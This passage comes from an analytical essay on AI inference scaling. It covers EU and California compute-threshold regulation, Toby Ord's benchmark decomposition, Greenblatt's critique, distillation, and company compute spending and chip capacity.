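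Ruiloba Portilla considers this a more serious challenge to thresholds than inference-at-deployment. Developers increasingly train small models on more text than is most efficient for training, which makes them cheaper to run, and falling prices make it cheaper to generate long reasoning as training data. Both trends would help such a process. But both would also occur if companies only wanted to serve customers at lower cost, so they are weak evidence that anyone is using it.

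If the method worked, progress could speed up without outsiders knowing. Inference used during training counts towards the EU's threshold, but according to Ord the threshold triggers oversight only when a company places the model on the EU market. Before then, a laboratory could use a much better model internally. Politicians and the public could not try it or tell whether human-level AI was closer than they thought. Ord therefore wants companies to disclose what their systems can do and how they plan to improve them in the near term. Disclosure would be useful even if distillation fails, because a laboratory can give an existing model vastly more inference for its own purposes.

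### Legal remedies

Regulators can keep a training threshold and also test models more realistically. According to Ord, the EU's Code of Practice, which spells out the AI Act's duties for the most advanced models, already requires developers to account for inference compute. Caparelli Piochi would go further and have developers declare the largest reasoning budget per call, test for dangerous capabilities at that budget, and keep logs of the model's reasoning in high-risk uses. The "inference gap" in the title is the difference between what training compute suggests a model can do and what it can do with extended inference.

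A limit on each call leaves out much of that difference, because an AI agent can make hundreds of calls in one task. Goemans and colleagues suggest testing what a person could get from a model with given resources and time. This standard is better because it includes repeated attempts, though developers still can't anticipate every use.

Ord also suggests a second, lower threshold of perhaps 10^24 FLOP for models whose later training prepares them for heavy inference. It would cover R1 but make the rules more complicated. Alternatively, regulators could classify models by what they can do. Under Article 51 of the *EU AI Act*, the European Commission can already designate a model as a systemic risk because of its capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. Because the 10^25 threshold creates only a presumption, the EU can designate a model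 like the one in Ord's example, provided that someone notices what it can do. Ord says that California has no such option under SB 53.

Another approach is to regulate companies instead of individual models. Ord thinks this may help with secret progress inside laboratories. Goemans and colleagues support it as a foundation for other rules, such as an extra review before a company offers extended reasoning. They concede that it works poorly for open-weight models, which anyone can run, and that licensing could favour established companies. They also discuss having cloud providers look for unusual surges in inference, but they doubt that misuse would stand out, and privacy law may prevent closer checks.

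Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the EU's rules have applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce them by evaluating models, restricting access to them and fining their providers up to 3% of global turnover. The treatment of inference has a weaker legal basis. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, explains that following the Code of Practice does not give providers the presumption of compliance that following formal technical standards would. The Commission had not yet requested such standards for general-purpose models.

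The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold itself, and it has been under pressure to raise it. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported a revision that would also let developers contest the presumption. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that by April 2026 the Commission had not committed to an update, although tens of models were likely to cross the threshold within months. Raising the threshold would reduce the number of models to supervise, but more models that rely on heavy inference would fall below it, and the Commission would have to find those by their capabilities.

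Even the current compute threshold depends largely on what companies report. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes a November 2026 open letter to EU leaders whose signatories wanted the EU to be able to verify companies' statements about compute use and test results. California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, uses both a training compute threshold and a revenue test to decide which companies have transparency duties. A company that keeps all its training runs below 10^26 FLOP does not have those duties, however much compute it uses for inference.

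## The evidence for a lasting shift to inference, October 2025 to December 2026

Ord's worries about governance were based on the assumption that companies would improve AI mainly by using more computation for each answer. In October 2025 he tried to measure how much of the recent progress had come that way. Company accounts and chip sales have since given a rough idea of how much computation is used to run models for customers.

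### Ord's decomposition of benchmark gains

RL can improve a model's answers at a given length, and it can teach the model to make good use of a much longer answer. Only the second effect makes every answer more expensive. Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, published on 3 October 2025, separates the two effects using data from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computation behind AI. The data cover Anthropic's reasoning model Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Ord assumes was its base model.

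Ord plotted the reasoning model's scores against the logarithm of the number of tokens it wrote, and the points lay close to a straight line. The base model was a single point slightly below that line. The vertical gap between that point and the line is the improvement RL added at the same number of tokens. The rest of the improvement comes from longer answers.

On MATH level 5, a set of hard competition problems, the gap was 6 percentage points. Reasoning up to 30 times as long added another 28, so longer reasoning accounts for 28 of the 34 points, or 82%. Ord found the same pattern on GPQA Diamond and on a mock version of the AIME:

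| Benchmark | Points from RL at a fixed length | Points from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On a line like this, every doubling of the tokens adds the same number of points. A thirtyfold increase is about five doublings, so each doubling added nearly 6 points on MATH level 5. RL's separate contribution was therefore about equal to the gain from doubling the length of the answers.

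Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had earlier credited RL with about half of the gain. They compared the base model with the reasoning model with its reasoning switched off. But even then the reasoning model wrote about twice as much, so some of the gain they credited to RL came from longer answers. Ord corrects for this by comparing the models at equal length.

The percentages show how much of the improvement requires more tokens at inference, not what caused it. RL was needed for both parts, because a model without that training gains little from many more tokens, as DeepSeek's test of GPT-4o suggested. The evidence also covers only one pair of models and three tests in mathematics and science. Scores can't exceed 100%, and Ord accepts that an S-shaped curve would probably fit the AIME results better than a straight line, though he found that RL's part stays smaller with any such curve.

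A bigger limitation is that Ord measured the step from an ordinary model to a reasoning model, which a company takes only once. Testing whether progress depends on ever longer reasoning would require comparing successive reasoning models that differ only in the amount of RL. Outsiders can't do this with public models because each release includes other improvements.

In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, another essay from October 2025, Ord estimated that it takes about 10,000 times more RL compute to match the benefit of 100 times more inference. The first increases add little to total training compute, since RL began as a small part of it. DeepSeek could have multiplied R1's 147,000 GPU hours of extra training by 19 before matching the GPU hours used to train the base model. Multiplying R1's extra training by 10,000 would take 1.47 billion GPU hours, or about $2.9 billion at $2 an hour.

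That is a lot of money, but the company would pay it only once. If R1's extra training used as much computation per GPU hour as its base model's training did, a 10,000-fold increase would take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. Giving R1 100 times more inference on competition problems would use the same amount after about 24 billion answers. OpenAI has about a billion users, so a company of its size could plausibly reach that number. The extra RL might then be the cheaper choice, even at Ord's unfavourable exchange rate. This assumes that the exchange rate holds over a 10,000-fold increase and that the company can find enough problems to train on, and neither is certain.

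### Larger tasks and costlier answers

Ryan Greenblatt objected in Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* that rising inference costs are not always a bad sign. A model may use more computation on the same task, or it may attempt a larger task that would also take a person longer. He distinguishes the two by measuring the model's cost as a fraction of a person's cost for the same work.

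Suppose a person charges $100 an hour and a model does an hour's work for $2. If the next model does eight hours' work for $16, it uses eight times as much inference per task but still costs 2% of the human price. If it instead costs $16 to do the one-hour task, that is 16% of the human price. Greenblatt reserves the term "inference scaling" for this second kind of increase, which a company can repeat only until the model costs as much as the person it would replace.

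Greenblatt expects each model's cost to grow in proportion to the size of the task up to some point, as a person's does. Past that point, extra computation helps less. For instance, in work that is easy to check, eight times as much inference might only double the length of the tasks a model can complete. He suspects that new models in 2025 mostly extended the range over which cost stays proportional. He makes an exception for the systems that reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which probably used much more inference relative to human cost.

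Greenblatt's charts use made-up data, and he presents his view of 2025 as a suspicion, so his post offers a better way to ask the question but no measurements. A commenter suggests a simple test, checking whether inference costs double faster than the length of the tasks that models can complete.

Ord's results count as inference scaling by Greenblatt's definition, because the benchmark problems stayed the same while the answers got longer. But the answers were still cheap compared with human work. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* gives prices that imply about $30 per million output tokens for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. At that rate, an answer of 8,793 tokens, R1's average on competition mathematics, would cost 26 cents. A company could spend many times that on an answer before a mathematician became cheaper. Ord is right that longer reasoning produced most of the gains he measured, but this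 doesn't mean such gains are about to run out.

The distinction makes little difference to Nvidia, since larger tasks need chips as well.

### Distilling the reasoning

Long reasoning may also require so much compute only temporarily, because a laboratory can distil it into a model that needs less. A smaller model that reasons at the same length uses fewer operations per token. If the distilled model learns to answer at once, it uses fewer tokens, which would undo the increase that reasoning models brought.

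Falling prices fit the first kind of saving. Epoch AI puts Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model, close to the level that GPT-5 reached in August 2025, and its tokens cost 7.5 times less than those of the more capable GPT-5.5. But better chips, software and training data also lower prices, and Moonshot, which sells Kimi K2.6, probably charges little more than the model costs to run. We therefore can't tell from the price alone how much distillation contributed.

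There is less evidence for the second kind. Ord's figures suggest that 4 to 9 points of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ability had moved into short answers, while 15 to 45 points still required longer reasoning. Anthropic may not have been trying to shorten the answers, so the figures don't rule out a method that would shorten them.

Either kind lowers the cost of what models can already do. So far, the laboratories have gone back to long reasoning to reach the next level of capability. Whether cheaper copies then reduce total computation depends on how much demand grows as prices fall, which is the price elasticity in the Jevons argument.

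### R&D and inference in company accounts

A lasting shift to inference should also be visible in what AI companies spend. The best figures are Epoch AI's estimates, to which the table adds percentages:

| Company and period | R&D compute | Inference | Inference share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 26% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about half of $16.3 billion | about half | about 50% |
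| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 40% |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 21% |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 5% |

The 2024 figures for OpenAI come from documents that the company showed investors in September of that year, so they include a forecast for the last three months. Epoch AI also had to guess how many years OpenAI was spreading its research costs over. For 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) says only that compute was "divided roughly evenly". The total of $16.3 billion comes from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). The research firm Sacra puts OpenAI's inference costs that year at $8.4 billion, about half of that total.

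Leaked accounts show a smaller shift. Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* gives figures from audited documents that the Financial Times verified. In 2025 OpenAI paid Microsoft, its main cloud supplier, $10.59 billion recorded as research and development and $6.05 billion recorded as cost of revenue, the cost of providing its products. If all of this was for compute, inference made up 36% of it. OpenAI's entire cost of revenue was $7.5 billion, less than Sacra's figure for inference alone. Either OpenAI recorded some inference under other headings, such as marketing, or Sacra's figure is too high.

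OpenAI's inference share therefore rose in 2025 from about a quarter to between a third and a half. Its spending on inference grew at least threefold, while its R&D compute at most roughly doubled. This supports Ord's prediction about deployment, but R&D still took at least half of the compute. The rise also may not last. Epoch reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, and Sacra gives a projection of $14.1 billion for inference. These figures would put the share at 28%, almost back to its 2024 level, although they may come from plans made at different times.

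Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's inference spending from a reported gross margin of 40% on revenue of $4.5 billion, which leaves $2.7 billion for the cost of serving customers, and counted all of it as compute. The figures for the two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, are more reliable because they come from documents published for their stock market listings. Both companies had few paying customers, so their low inference shares are weak evidence of what happens once a product is popular.

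Reports on Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October 2026 before selling shares to the public, suggest that the filing does not provide a newer split of compute between R&D and inference. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, gives a single compute figure of $5.6 billion for the second quarter of 2026, when revenue was $11.6 billion. According to Sacra, compute and infrastructure cost $9.9 billion in the third quarter, including spending that did not go towards serving customers' requests.

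Serving customers cost Anthropic 60% of its revenue in 2025. At that rate, it would have spent about $7 billion on inference in the second quarter of 2026, which is more than its whole compute bill. It must therefore have spent a smaller share of its revenue on inference, but the published totals don't show how much smaller, so its inference spending can't be estimated from revenue.

The market research firm Gartner forecast that inference would account for 55% of spending on AI-optimised cloud infrastructure in 2026. This spending covers what customers rent from cloud companies for AI work but not the chips that Google and Meta use themselves, so the forecast isn't evidence of a rise from OpenAI's 50%.

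The companies' inference shares are not strictly comparable either. Anthropic pays for the computation when customers use Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud, and counts all the revenue. Before 2026, when Microsoft sold OpenAI's models, Microsoft paid for the chips and OpenAI received a fifth of the revenue. Epoch AI thinks these chips could have equalled as much as a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet. Adding that many would raise OpenAI's inference share for 2025 from 50% to 60%.

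RL causes a larger problem, because companies record the cost of the tokens it generates as R&D. The cost of much the same work on the same chips can therefore appear under either heading. The accounts are a fair guide to Ord's inference-at-deployment, but they do not show his inference-during-training separately, so total inference must be higher than the table suggests. Researchers' own use of AI adds to this, since running a coding agent is inference whatever heading its cost goes under. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents was recently doubling about every month.

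All these splits cover a limited part of the industry. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that OpenAI used only 10 to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

### Capacity, tokens and capital spending

Total compute grew very quickly, so inference compute would have too, even if its share of the total had stayed constant. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power rose about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. In November 2026, Epoch AI found that computing capacity across the industry had grown 2.6-fold in a year, while the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold. Each unit of computing capacity could therefore do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. The agent figures describe what the chips could do if companies used them for agents, but companies could also have used them for training.

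Epoch AI compared supply with demand in more detail. It estimated that Nvidia's newest chips, which made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power, could have produced between 500 million and 20 billion output tokens a second at the end of 2025 if all of them had run Kimi K2.6. The upper figure is for requests with 8,000 tokens of input, and the lower one is for requests with 128,000, which some coding agents need. Epoch expected this capacity to grow 3.4-fold a year for a model of fixed size.

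There are only rough indicators of demand. Google reported processing 1.2 billion tokens a second, and the research group Exponential View estimated the total for all providers at about 5 billion, most of them probably input tokens. Both figures had been growing about tenfold a year. If demand grows tenfold a year and supply grows 3.4-fold, the ratio of demand to supply almost triples each year.

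That statement is about growth, and Epoch estimates that the chips could still have handled all of these tokens at short and medium lengths. The shortage appears when Epoch assumes that every software engineer who uses AI daily uses it as heavily as Meta's staff do or as Apple's rules allow. This would require between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second, which the chips would struggle to supply with very long inputs. The upper figure is generous because it assumes every engineer would spend Apple's limit of $300 a day.

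Anthropic showed more direct signs of scarcity. It reduced customers' quotas at busy times, and Sacra reports that it blamed a fall in its margin in the third quarter of 2026 mainly on $5 billion of more expensive short-term compute. A company with spare chips would not have bought that compute, so the purchase shows that Anthropic had too little capacity for its plans. It does not show whether customers or research projects caused the shortage.

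The largest technology companies expect demand to continue. Tom's Hardware (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, put the four companies' capital spending for 2025 at about $410 billion, so $725 billion would be a 77% increase. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) similarly forecast nearly $700 billion for the big cloud companies. In June, Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reported that five of them, including Oracle, were on course to spend more on investment in the third quarter than their operations brought in.

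Those sums are poor evidence about inference. They include spending on buildings and equipment for training, and some of the money pays for capacity that will open years later. They also reflect executives' expectations, which investors questioned in January 2025.

### Users, agents and longer reasoning

More people using AI, more work by agents and longer reasoning would all increase the number of tokens, and the published totals don't separate these causes. Epoch AI says it doesn't know which models process the tokens or how much the length of inputs has grown. A tenfold rise in tokens could mean ten times as many similar requests, or the same number of requests with ten times as many tokens each.

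Some of the growth has little to do with long reasoning. Epoch thinks Google is probably the largest producer of tokens because of the summaries it puts above search results. People were already making those searches, so Google can generate many more tokens without gaining users or lengthening its models' reasoning.

Meta is the clearest case of heavy use by a fixed group of people. Its 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, or about 24 million per person per day. Epoch assumes 25 input tokens for every output token, which leaves about 1 million output tokens per person per day. R1 would generate that much on more than 100 competition problems, and few people ask a chatbot that many hard questions in a day, so agents probably account for most of the output. If Epoch's ratio is right, 96% of the tokens are input, such as program files and the record of the model's earlier steps.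 Doubling the length of the reasoning would then add at most 4% to the total, unless the reasoning was fed back in as input at later steps.

Agents can also need more hardware without producing more output, if their inputs are longer. Epoch AI estimates that the same chips can produce one-fortieth as many output tokens with the longest inputs as with the shortest. Huang's argument in March 2025 was mostly about the length of the answer, but for agents the length of the input may matter more. To measure how much each cause contributed, researchers would need the number of requests over time, with separate counts of input, reasoning and final-answer tokens.
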